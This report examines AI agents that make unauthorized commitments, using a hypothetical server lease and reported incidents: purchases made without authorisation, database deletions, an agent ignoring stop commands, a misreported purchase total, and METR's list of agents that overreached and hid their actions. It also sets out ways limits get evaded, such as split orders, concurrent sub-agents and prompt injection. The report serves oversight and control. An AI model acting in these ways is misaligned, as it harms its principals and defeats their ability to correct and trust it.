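# Unauthorized commitments by AI agents and the time available to catch them

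## What is an unauthorized commitment, and what does it mean to catch one in time?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as ordering, paying or signing, towards a goal that someone has given it. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and whatever the principal has allowed it to do is its authority. A commitment is an act that leaves the principal owing something: a payment, an accepted contract, a promise to a stranger, a rented computer that bills by the hour. When the agent's authority did not cover the act, the commitment is unauthorized. (US federal procurement rules use the same phrase more narrowly, for an agreement that an official had no power to make.)

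Older software rarely raised this problem, because the user chose each step. Cheong, Hua and colleagues write in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the user now names a goal and the system picks the means. If a user asks an agent to move the afternoon's meetings around a dentist's appointment, the agent reads the calendars, writes to the other people and proposes new times. It may also confirm things, place holds and make statements that outsiders rely on. Some of those are commitments, and the user may never see them.

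### How widely agents can now spend

Two consumer products brought such agents to a mass audience in the autumn of 2026. In September, Meta (2026) introduced Muse, an agent that can open a browser, fill in forms, negotiate, and keep working after its user closes the app. Muse passed 10 million active users in November, according to ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026). OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, in late September and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). Dots can connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, and US subscribers on that plan can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).

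The sums agents spend are still small. Over the Black Friday weekend, agents ordered about $20 million of goods through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, while Americans spent $48.6 billion online. The German market report *KI-Agenten gehen einkaufen* (2026) puts this at 0.04%. Link covers only part of the market, but the consultancy Bain's worldwide estimate is also small, at about 0.4%. However, weekly agent spending through Link has risen almost a hundredfold since early September, and single purchases on Black Friday ranged from under a dollar to over $10,000.

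Both companies put an approval gate in front of purchases, meaning a step at which the agent must wait for a person's consent. Muse needs a separate approval for each purchase even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card, as GeekRadar explained in *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). ChatGPT Wallet asks for a face or fingerprint check each time, but OpenAI plans to let users pre-approve purchases within limits, according to Perez, in *ChatGPT's new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you*. Walmart already lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) notes. (If Walmart's own systems enforce the cap, it is a hard limit: the agent cannot pass it by deciding to.)

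So the trend is towards agents asking fewer questions, partly for convenience and partly because people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex. *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta executives acknowledged this risk. Users look cautious for now. In a Salesforce survey of more than 2,500 consumers, which the Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος covered in *Salesforce* (2026), only 9% of people with a personal agent gave it unlimited access to their financial details, and 36% had set up a separate card for it.

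In one week of October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup each said they do not let outside agents act freely inside customer accounts, while Wells Fargo rewrote its terms to put the risk on the customer, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Part of the worry is that an agent with the customer's password looks like the customer to the bank. It has the same permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail, so the bank cannot tell what the customer authorised. The restrictions are mostly precautionary so far. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports behind them do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses.

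### A server lease on a Friday evening

Suppose a firm lets its AI purchasing agent place orders with a total value of up to $10,000. At 18:00 on a Friday, the agent accepts a 12-month lease on a server at $1,500 a month. Each payment is far below the limit, but the lease commits the firm to $18,000, which is $8,000 too much. The employee who reviews the agent's orders next checks them at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later.

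By then the firm may have paid $1,500, or nothing, so anyone watching only the bank account will see at most an ordinary charge. But the commitment is the whole lease, which the firm took on at acceptance. The $18,000 is also the firm's exposure, the most it can lose before someone stops the agent, if the agent signs nothing else over the weekend.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses the word "mandate" for the record of what a principal has authorised an agent to do: the goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints, all of which the principal can revoke. Consumer tools now let people write fairly detailed mandates. Muse users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, and Visa and OpenAI have announced spending caps and merchant restrictions for agents, as Axios reported in *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). The firm's mandate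 is a single line, and "orders of up to $10,000" doesn't specify whether a lease counts as one order or twelve, so the agent may not know which the firm meant.

Breaches that appear only when commitments are considered together also occur outside leases. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand marketplace in which AI agents trade for their users. In one of the failures it tracks, a seller's agent with a single phone promises it to one buyer for $200 and then to another for $210. Either deal looks reasonable alone. All five of the tested models attempted this kind of double promise under ordinary instructions.

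A commitment doesn't have to involve a payment either. Matt J. Robb, a Muse user, said the agent was handling his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard when it agreed a sale, gave the buyer a location and arranged an evening pickup, all without his approval. The buyer came to his building at about 21:15. At 21:27 the buyer received an automated message saying that Robb was there, although he was not available. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* presents Robb's own account, with screenshots, which does not settle why Muse went ahead. The agent apparently treated the pickup as part of the task he had given it, not as an action that needed separate consent.

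The server supplier may have had good reason to think that the agent could sign, because the firm had given the agent a company account and paid for its earlier orders. Lawyers call this apparent authority, meaning authority that an outsider reasonably believes the agent has because of what the principal said or did. We assume for now that the lease binds the firm.

### Overreach, bad choices and hijacking

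Suppose the agent had leased the server for $700 a month, $8,400 in all, when another supplier offered the same machine for $400 a month. It would have stayed within its authority but chosen badly. US agency law, which covers people who act for others, distinguishes between these two kinds of failure. According to Cheong and colleagues, a human agent owes a duty of obedience, which means acting only within the scope of actual authority and following lawful instructions, and a separate duty of care, which concerns diligence and competence. They argue that AI agents can fulfil neither duty, but the distinction is still useful for classifying the $18,000 lease as a failure of obedience and the overpriced lease as a failure of care.

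Visa had 22 shopping agents make 15 purchases each, of a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% ended in a product that suited the user, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox?* reports that in more than half of the failed runs, the agent bought something that did not meet the customer's stated requirements. Some of the remaining 43% may be unauthorized commitments, but the figure does not measure how often they occur. If a customer asks for a 55-inch screen and the agent buys a 43-inch one, the agent's authority to buy it depends on whether the size was a preference or a condition of buying.

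Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who collected 695 publicly reported incidents with AI agents, describe a clearer breach in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an earlier agent, to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card, though he had authorised only a search.

CBS News's *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes a startup founder, Sebastian Heyneman, who told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent found him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. The article mentions no price limit. If Heyneman set none, it is hard to say whether the agent exceeded its authority or used it with poor judgment, and a monitoring system would have had no limit to check the fee against.

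An outsider can also cause the act, either by stealing the agent's credentials or by planting text that the agent takes for instructions (prompt injection). In one incident that Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected, an attacker got into a trading agent's dashboard and used deceptive prompts to make the agent move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until 55.5 ETH, about $106,200 in cryptocurrency, had left the wallet. National Law Review lists "mandate violations", in which an agent exceeds a spending limit or acts beyond the customer's consent, separately from account takeover and prompt injection.

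Prompt injection blurs the line between an agent's mistake and an outsider's misuse of the account, since the agent itself places the order. The firm still needs to know the cause to prevent a repeat. A tighter spending limit will not keep out someone who has the password, and an agent that misjudges what a lease costs will keep doing so after the password is changed. But the firm has the same number of hours to cancel the order in either case.

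### The timeline of a breach

The moments below occur in most such events. The order can vary, and some of them may never come.

| Moment | Meaning | In the server lease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority granted | The principal sets what the agent may do | Weeks earlier: the firm sets the $10,000 limit |
| Action begun | The agent takes its first step towards the commitment | Friday 17:20: it asks the supplier for terms |
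| First visible sign | Something appears that a person could recognise as a warning | Friday 17:45: a draft with a 12-month term reaches the agent's log |
| Binding point | The principal can no longer withdraw freely | Friday 18:00: the agent accepts |
| Detection | Someone able to stop the breach knows of it | Monday 09:00: the reviewer opens the list |
| Stop | The agent can make no further commitments | Monday 09:10: the reviewer suspends its account |
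| End of the reversal window | The last chance to cancel, dispute or get a refund passes | Depends on the supplier's terms |

The detection delay runs from the breach to detection, here 63 hours. The reversal window runs from the binding point to the time in the last row of the table. Whether the delay is short enough depends on how long the supplier allows free cancellation. If it allows 72 hours, the window stays open until 18:00 on Monday and the reviewer has nine hours left. If it allows 48 hours, the window closed on Sunday evening, 15 hours before anyone looked.

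"In time" therefore depends on what the firm wants to achieve. Before 18:00 on Friday it can prevent the commitment. Between then and the end of the window it can reverse it. Afterwards it can only contain the damage, for instance by making sure that the agent does not sign a second lease while the first one runs. (If the reviewer sees the lease on Monday and simply lets it run, the firm may also end up having accepted it. Lawyers call that ratification.)

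Proposals for supervising agents place the check at different points on this timeline. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) puts a person at the "commitment boundary", where routine reorders go through but a multi-year exclusive contract above the agent's threshold waits for the procurement director. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case similar to the server lease. A company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the figure to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The case shows that "authority granted" need not be a single moment. The paper suggests a final confirmation before the binding point and a cooling-off period that creates a reversal window after it.

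The first visible sign can shift more than any other item in the table. *BazaarBench* follows each failure through five stages: the agent's recorded reasoning, an attempt, its arrival with another participant, that participant's response, and the final outcome. Under this scheme, a warning can appear before the agent acts, if someone keeps and reads its reasoning. But when an agent clicks "accept" on a standard web page, there may be no sign until the confirmation email arrives, after the binding point has passed.

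### Three ways of noticing too late

"It happened before the reviewers noticed" can describe quite different failures. Wang, Zhu and colleagues keep three of them apart in their taxonomy.

In the server lease example so far, nobody read the draft. It sat in the log for 15 minutes before the agent accepted it, and a person who read it in that time could have stopped the order. In the taxonomy, this is a failure that "goes undetected". For example, a coding agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the flaw went out in more than 170 apps before anyone caught it.

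If the reviewer is at her desk on Friday evening with the log open, but the agent accepts the terms within a second of receiving them, she notices at once and is still too late to prevent anything, because the sign and the binding point come at the same time. Wang, Zhu and colleagues class this as "no timely intervention". Their example is a Cursor coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Closer watching would not have helped, so preventing such cases requires an earlier sign or a delay before the agent acts.

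Or she reads the draft at 17:45 and presses stop, but the order still goes through. Similarly, an agent built on the software OpenClaw began mass-deleting a Gmail inbox and continued despite the user's repeated stop commands. In firms, a more common problem is probably that the reviewer has no right to suspend the agent, and the colleague who does is on a train. Because the person who sees a breach may be unable to stop it, detection as defined above happens only when someone who can stop it knows about it, in this case the colleague.

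Wang, Zhu and colleagues separated the last two failures only while revising their categories, because the incidents differed in what the user could have done. Their counts cannot show how often each failure occurs, since the collection holds only incidents that became public. The deletions are authority-limit breaches, actions past a limit that the principal set, which need not leave the principal owing anyone money. The same categories still apply to purchases. If the firm moved its review from Monday to 09:00 on Saturday, it would detect the purchase after 15 hours instead of 63, soon enough to cancel under either of the supplier's policies. The earlier review would not slow an agent that accepts terms within a second or fix a stop button that does not work.

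## How does an agent come to exceed its authority?

The server lease began with a loosely worded limit, but agents also exceed clear ones. The cause can lie in the model, the software around it or the way the principal has divided up the work. The seven mechanisms below often combine. For example, when OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for a journalist, it misread a request, had access to a saved credit card and skipped a confirmation step.

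### A request for information becomes a purchase

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced Operator on January 23 as an agent that could type, click and scroll in its own browser. Operator made a purchase for Geoffrey Fowler about two weeks later, on February 7 according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Fowler described the purchase in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He had given Operator his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered".

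Operator needed Fowler's logins for grocery delivery services to search them, and he handed them over without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts. The agent found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart, and he walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, his phone alerted him to a card charge. Operator had spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs priced at $13.19, with the rest going to a $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. It reported the purchase afterwards but gave the wrong total ($19.68).

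To learn the delivery cost on such sites, a shopper usually has to choose a product, add it to the cart and open the checkout page, which is one click from buying. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, treats these steps as increasing levels of action. It separates how well a product fits the user's preferences from how far the agent may go without asking, so even a perfect match may justify no more than a recommendation.

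The benchmark counts an agent as committing once it fills the cart, and in the main run 97% of these commits went as far as checkout or purchase. Llama-4-Maverick was an exception. In cases with weak grounds for acting, it committed 77% of the time by this count, but only 10% if a full cart doesn't count. This difference matters a lot to the principal because a full cart normally leaves nobody owing anything.

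OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for approval before any purchase. The company told Fowler that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It also promised to better detect ambiguous situations in which the model should ask. This suggests that the safeguard depended at least partly on the model recognising that it was about to buy something. If so, the misreading that caused the purchase could also have kept Operator from asking for approval.

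### Vague or conflicting instructions

An instruction can leave so much open that the agent has to fill in the terms of the deal. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reorder the usual printer toner. "Usual" could mean the last toner bought, the one bought most often, the user's favourite brand or whatever the employer's approved vendor sells. Suppose the toner is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery to keep the office from running out. The purchase satisfies the agent's substitution rule and stays under its spending threshold, but the office manager disputes the charge as unauthorised.

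FBT Gibbons distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is what the software lets the agent do, such as spend up to $500 on office supplies. Authority depends on what the principal communicated, and a $500 limit doesn't settle whether the agent may change brands, sign up for a subscription or use an unfamiliar shop. The more of these choices the agent makes, the harder it is to show that the principal authorised this particular purchase and not just something like it.

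The Davos case probably belongs here. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of the original New York Times report, Sebastian Heyneman asked his agent one evening in January to arrange a speech at the World Economic Forum, then went to bed. The agent searched for people connected with the event, texted them and had a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. CBS News gave the price of the speaking slot as $30,000 and did not make clear whether the agent had accepted it, but the New York Times report settles both points.

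According to the same report, this went against Heyneman's original instructions, which the report does not quote. That makes overreach more likely than poor judgment, but without the wording we can't tell which limit the agent broke. Andrew Lee, whose company built the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. Lee has an obvious interest in blaming the prompt, but his explanation is plausible. If a user asks for a speaking slot and also asks the agent not to spend much, and every available slot is expensive, the agent must disregard one of the instructions or report that it cannot follow both.

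Heyneman could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend. The agreement apparently came from a text conversation, with no checkout page where a payment system could have asked for his consent.

When both sides use agents, the agents may also understand the deal differently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this "semantic divergence" and recommends that organisations agree in advance what terms such as "place order" and "authorise payment" mean. A buyer's agent might use "place order" for a request that its principal still has to confirm, while the seller's agent treats it as final and ships the goods.

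### A limit that exists only as words

Even when the principal states a clear limit, it may appear only in the prompt. The model then produces its next action from the limit together with the goal, the web pages it has visited and the other side's messages. If no other software checks the price against the limit, the limit holds only as long as the model gives it enough weight.

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere saw agents exceed their authority in simulated sales between AI agents. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a price of $900 and accepted it, which committed the buyer to $400 more than the budget. Although this was 10% below the list price, the agent should have declined or at least asked the buyer first.

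A test that counts closed deals would score the iPhone purchase as a success. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on a person's behalf, therefore requires an agreement within the mandate when one is possible and no agreement when none is. It also separates the worst terms an agent may accept from its authority to take binding steps. An agent that bought the iPhone for $450 would still exceed its authority if the buyer had asked it only to negotiate and report back.

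An agent can also exceed its authority because an instruction has dropped out of the text the model reads. A model can take in only so much text at once, and an agent's software often shortens the older parts to make room, which can include a limit the user set at the start. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, and it had behaved well on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, it mass-deleted emails and ignored her commands to stop. She later explained that the inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from the English accountancy institute.

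Even when a rule stays in view, its wording may not fit the case. The Cursor agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds had a written rule against destructive commands, and when the founder asked for an explanation it replied that it had violated every principle it was given. But the rule it quoted, as ICAEW reproduces it, covers commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Read literally, it does not mention databases at all. (The agent's confession is also weak evidence about the cause, because a model writes such explanations afterwards and they need not match whatever produced the action.)

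Wang and colleagues describe a case with a clearer prohibition. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. If a database setting had enforced the freeze, the deletion would have failed regardless of how the model interpreted the instruction.

### Inherited access

An agent normally acts through an account, and when it uses a person's account, it gets all of that account's permissions. The systems it connects to check what the account is allowed to do, but they may have no way to check what the person wanted the agent to do.

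In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business AWS let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reports that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The resulting 13-hour interruption affected a service that customers use to track their cloud costs. Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators, with the same permissions. A change like this would normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers involved did not require it.

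Amazon replied that a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) was the cause, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the disruption affected only one service in one of its 39 regions and that it received no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

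The two accounts differ more about blame than about what happened, since both describe an agent with more access than its task required. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro "bypassed" the two-person sign-off, but that word may be too strong. If the role allowed one person to change the live system alone, there was no working check to bypass.

As Amazon says, the same role would have let an engineer delete the environment by hand, but companies often give people broad permissions because they trust them not to use all of them. An engineer who could delete a live system to fix a small problem would probably hesitate, and might ask a colleague. The agent got the engineer's permissions, but nothing guaranteed that it would hesitate too. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, so it no longer relies on the restraint of the engineer or the agent.

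The deletion created no debt for Amazon, but the same mechanism can create a commitment. Suppose our firm's purchasing agent uses the account of the procurement director, who may sign for up to $100,000. The $18,000 lease would then pass every check in the ordering system, although the agent's own limit is $10,000.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, would prevent anyone who receives delegated authority from having permissions the delegator lacks, a wider scope, a larger budget than the delegator has left or a later expiry date. An agent that needs more would have to get a new grant from someone independent. This rule would keep the purchasing agent within the director's $100,000, but the firm would still have to limit the delegation to $10,000, because sharing a login in full passes on all the authority attached to it.

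### Stale authority

An agent's authority can change while it is working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical company whose agent begins a negotiation with a $20,000 limit. Server maintenance stretches the talks over several days, and in that time the company corrects the limit to $10,000 in its identity and access management system, the software that records who may do what. The agent read its limit only at the start, so it never reads the new figure.

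In this case the limit was clear and recorded in a proper system. The company corrected it before the deal became binding, but the agent used an old copy. Once the deal is done, the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, and the seller may already have set stock aside or shipped the goods.

An agent can exceed its authority by relying on a limit that has changed since it last checked. Programmers call this a "time of check to time of use" error. If an agent checks its limit only at the start of a three-day negotiation, it can use an outdated figure for almost 72 hours. Checking daily reduces the maximum to 24 hours, and checking immediately before acceptance reduces it to the time between checking and accepting, perhaps a second.

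Checking a limit more often doesn't help an agent that is cut off from the system where the limit is stored. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* notes that a withdrawal of authority may not reach a disconnected task immediately, so it gives each grant an expiry time and a maximum tolerable delay for news of its withdrawal. If a grant lasts an hour, the agent loses its authority within the hour even if the news never arrives.

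Agents also pick up old limits from notes that they or other agents made earlier. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tests whether agents verify these notes. In one scenario, an archived note warns against making a cheap vendor the only supplier for a critical line because only 61% of its deliveries were on time. On day 63, a new review withdraws the warning because the vendor's on-time rate reached 96% and 97% in the two latest quarters. An agent that trusts the old note would turn down a supplier that the company now approves. An agent that trusts an outdated approval makes an unauthorized commitment if it orders from a supplier that the company has since barred.

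### Small commitments add up

A principal usually cares about the total, but many controls check each transaction separately. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) studies workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole violates the policy. In one example, an agent that buys office supplies needs approval for any single purchase above $100 and may spend no more than $250 a day. It makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each passes the $100 check, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit, which no check covers.

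Instalments also hide the total. If the firm's accounting system adds up what the agent has paid on the server lease, the total is $9,000 after six months and $10,500 after seven. An alarm at $10,000 would go off with the seventh payment, roughly half a year after the agent committed to the full $18,000. Splitting an order can hide the total within a single day. If an agent needs $15,000 of equipment and places two orders of $7,500, perhaps because two suppliers have stock, each order passes a $10,000 check on single orders.

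An amount can also grow after the check. Kurady and colleagues call this "threshold laundering", although it can happen unintentionally. In their example, an insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The first document lists $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds $75,000, and the insurer quotes automatically on an account with $285,000 of losses. A purchasing agent could do the same by adding a $1,200 support contract after a $9,500 server has passed the check.

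The figure can also shrink before it is checked. In another of their insurance examples, an account with three or more material exceptions must go to a person. The first step finds four. Later steps resolve one as an address error, remove another as a duplicate and classify a third as immaterial, so the step that decides who reviews the account counts only one. Or suppose a firm requires approval for orders above $10,000, and an $11,000 order includes $600 for delivery, $500 for installation and $300 for support. If three pieces of software each treat one of these as a separate expense, the approval gate receives an order for $9,600 and lets it through. Any one of these deductions would have left the order above the limit.

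Parallel agents make adding up much faster. Suppose the firm's purchasing agent hands its work to three sub-agents, still under a combined limit of $10,000. Each finds $4,000 of goods, checks that $4,000 is less than $10,000 and orders. The firm has now committed to $12,000, which is $2,000 too much, and every sub-agent has done its check correctly. The result depends on what they compare and when:

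| What each sub-agent checks | Orders placed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own order against the full $10,000 | 3 | $12,000 |
| The running total plus its own order, one sub-agent after another | 2 | $8,000 |
| The running total plus its own order, all three at the same moment | 3 | $12,000 |
| Its own order against a one-third share, about $3,333 | 0 | $0 |

In the second row, the third sub-agent finds $8,000 already spent and stops. In the third row, all three read a running total of zero before any of them has ordered, so the shared total does not help. Kurady and colleagues would class this as a race condition, an ordinary fault of programs that run at the same time, and keep it apart from their own category, which covers steps that run in sequence. Fixed shares do prevent the overrun, but here they also block two orders that the firm could have afforded. (A ledger that sets the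 money aside before each order goes out avoids both problems.)

The case in the first row is also the most dangerous, because the maximum spend grows with the number of agents. If three sub-agents each check only a single order against a $10,000 limit, they could together spend up to $30,000 by placing one order each, and ten could spend up to $100,000.

Some technology for agent payments is designed not to track cumulative spending. *AIP* (2026), a protocol that lets agents pass authority to one another in digital tokens, treats the budget in each token as a ceiling, not a running balance. The software that verifies the token doesn't add up past spending, so the system that runs the agents has to do it. A developer who mistook the token's budget for a shared balance would get the result in the first row of the table. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between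 agents, notes that card networks also authorise each agent payment independently. Some programmable wallets can enforce cumulative limits because they take past spending into account when they validate a payment.

*Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes another protocol for delegated authority, works through an example similar to the three-agent case. Two proposals of $4,000 arrive at the same moment when only $5,000 of the month's allowance remains, which is enough for either but not both.

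It is also hard to say which of the three sub-agents' orders was unauthorized. The third order to go through pushed the total over $10,000, but a network delay of a few milliseconds could have made a different order third. When the firm finds out, it needs to cancel only one order to get back to $8,000, and it can choose any order that the supplier still allows it to cancel.

### Persistence after a refusal

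An AI agent runs in a loop: it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that this loop lets the agent try another strategy when the first one fails. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from this ability. For example, when Operator was looking for cheap eggs and found that a shop had a $20 minimum order, it sensibly continued its search at another shop.

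A refusal often reaches the agent as a short message that its last action failed, just as a technical fault does. The agent should try again or go elsewhere when a website is down, but it should stop and tell someone when a payment system rejects an order for exceeding the limit. If it treats the rejection like an outage, it looks for another way to reach its goal, and it may find one that the restriction doesn't cover.

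Suppose the firm's ordering system rejects the $18,000 lease. The agent could report this and wait, or it could look for terms the system would accept for the same server, such as two six-month leases at $9,000 each. Both orders would then be within the limit, and only the rejected order just before them would distinguish this from a purchase split for an innocent reason. A reviewer who sees only accepted orders couldn't tell the two apart. An agent can also exceed its authority if it asks for approval, gets no answer and carries on because the task has a deadline.

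An agent can exceed its authority without any aim beyond finishing the task. Training may encourage this. Developers improve agents partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding results that a program can verify. If the program checks only whether the agent finished the task, getting around a restriction earns the same reward as using a permitted method. The size of this effect probably depends on how carefully a developer designs the rewards.

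### What a perfectly obedient agent would still do

An agent that followed every instruction it had, as its principal intended whenever that intent was clear, would not have bought Fowler's eggs. It would have turned down the $900 iPhone, and it would stop when a payment system refused an order. An agent turns a search into a purchase, puts its goal ahead of a written limit or persists after a refusal only when its model misunderstands what the principal wants or fails to act on it, so better models should make these failures rarer. But if the software has dropped a limit from the text the model reads, as apparently happened with Yue's inbox, even an obedient model cannot follow it.

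Stale authority and adding up require no mistake by the model. An obedient agent that still has the old limit of $20,000 will accept a price of $15,000, and three sub-agents will together order $12,000 of goods under a $10,000 limit if each is told to check only its own order. The fault lies in how the firm stores the limit and divides the work. Kurady and colleagues argue that more accurate checks on single steps cannot find such violations, because no single step contains the evidence. Testing each agent alone would not find them either.

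An obedient agent can still exceed its authority when it has vague instructions or inherited access. It cannot follow two instructions that conflict, and it has no instruction to follow if nobody has said whether overnight delivery is worth a premium. It could ask, but if it asked about every open detail, the user would save little effort by delegating the shopping. With a borrowed account, an obedient agent would keep to the limits it knew about. If nobody had told it that a change needs a second person's approval, it would be limited only by the account's permissions.

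## How often do agents break limits, and what do tests show?

There is no reliable figure for how often AI agents exceed their authority in ordinary use. Incident collections include only cases that went wrong. Tests also count cases that went right, but they mostly use invented tasks and simulated money.

### 695 public incidents

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University drew their incidents from two public repositories that together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each against the news reports behind it and dropped 255, about half of them because the system wasn't an agent.

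They sorted the remaining 695 into 12 failure modes, and one incident could fall under several. They also split the incidents by autonomy. At low autonomy, the user is involved in each contribution the agent makes. At high autonomy, the agent works alone between the points where the user is involved. Four of the modes matter most here (the percentages are shares of each column):

| Failure mode | All | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
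| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary violation: the agent did more than the user had delegated | 261 | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Overextended authority: a permission given for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |

Boundary violation is the most common of the 12 modes, but the category is very broad. It includes both Operator's egg purchase and an image generator that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. The figure of 261 therefore covers much more than unauthorized commitments.

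The last row shows the largest difference between the columns, which makes sense because an agent that works through many steps alone may return control only after it has taken the one that matters. However, Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of their counts. The 38% is a share of published failures, not of agent actions, and the repositories probably overrepresent severe cases, consumer products and stories from the English-language press. Failures that a company caught internally rarely appear. The comparison between columns is also partly a comparison of old systems with new ones, because the incidents span 2016 to 2026 and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years.

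The sorting seems sound, since two authors independently coded 139 of the incidents and agreed well on both the failure modes and the level of autonomy. The search was incomplete. The authors checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection, though none needed a new failure mode. If the other excluded records are similar, the search missed about 230 incidents and found roughly three quarters of the qualifying incidents in the repositories.

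Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected a smaller set of cases, all involving money. He found 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their AI computing budgets, across 21 software frameworks, in public issues on the programming platform GitHub. He also declines to estimate a rate, because he searched for overruns and has no count of the runs that stayed within budget.

Khan measured how often overruns result from a race condition, in which several agents read the same running total before any of them orders. His catalogue documents this fault in 11 incidents. When he reproduced it, the agents overspent in all 30 runs, compared with none of 30 when they used a properly locked shared counter. So a firm whose agents share a budget without such a counter can expect an overrun whenever they order at the same moment.

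### Agents that knowingly went too far

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, keeps a narrower list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR adds cases as it finds them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still reported 44 cases shortly after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

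METR scores each incident for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by acquiring or using resources it was not meant to have (METR, 2026). Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or hide what it had done. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

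Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 ranks the incidents within each tier. The scores are a poor guide to cost. The $18,000 server lease might not qualify for the list, because an agent that misread its limit did not knowingly exceed it.

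The list also depends on where its incidents came from. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, picking the most interesting from a quick review of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the safety documents it publishes with its models), three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's large share may be mostly due to how much it publishes.

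METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs. It therefore concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if the companies had applied it. However, an agent that erased its traces would be unlikely to be among the 44. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report.

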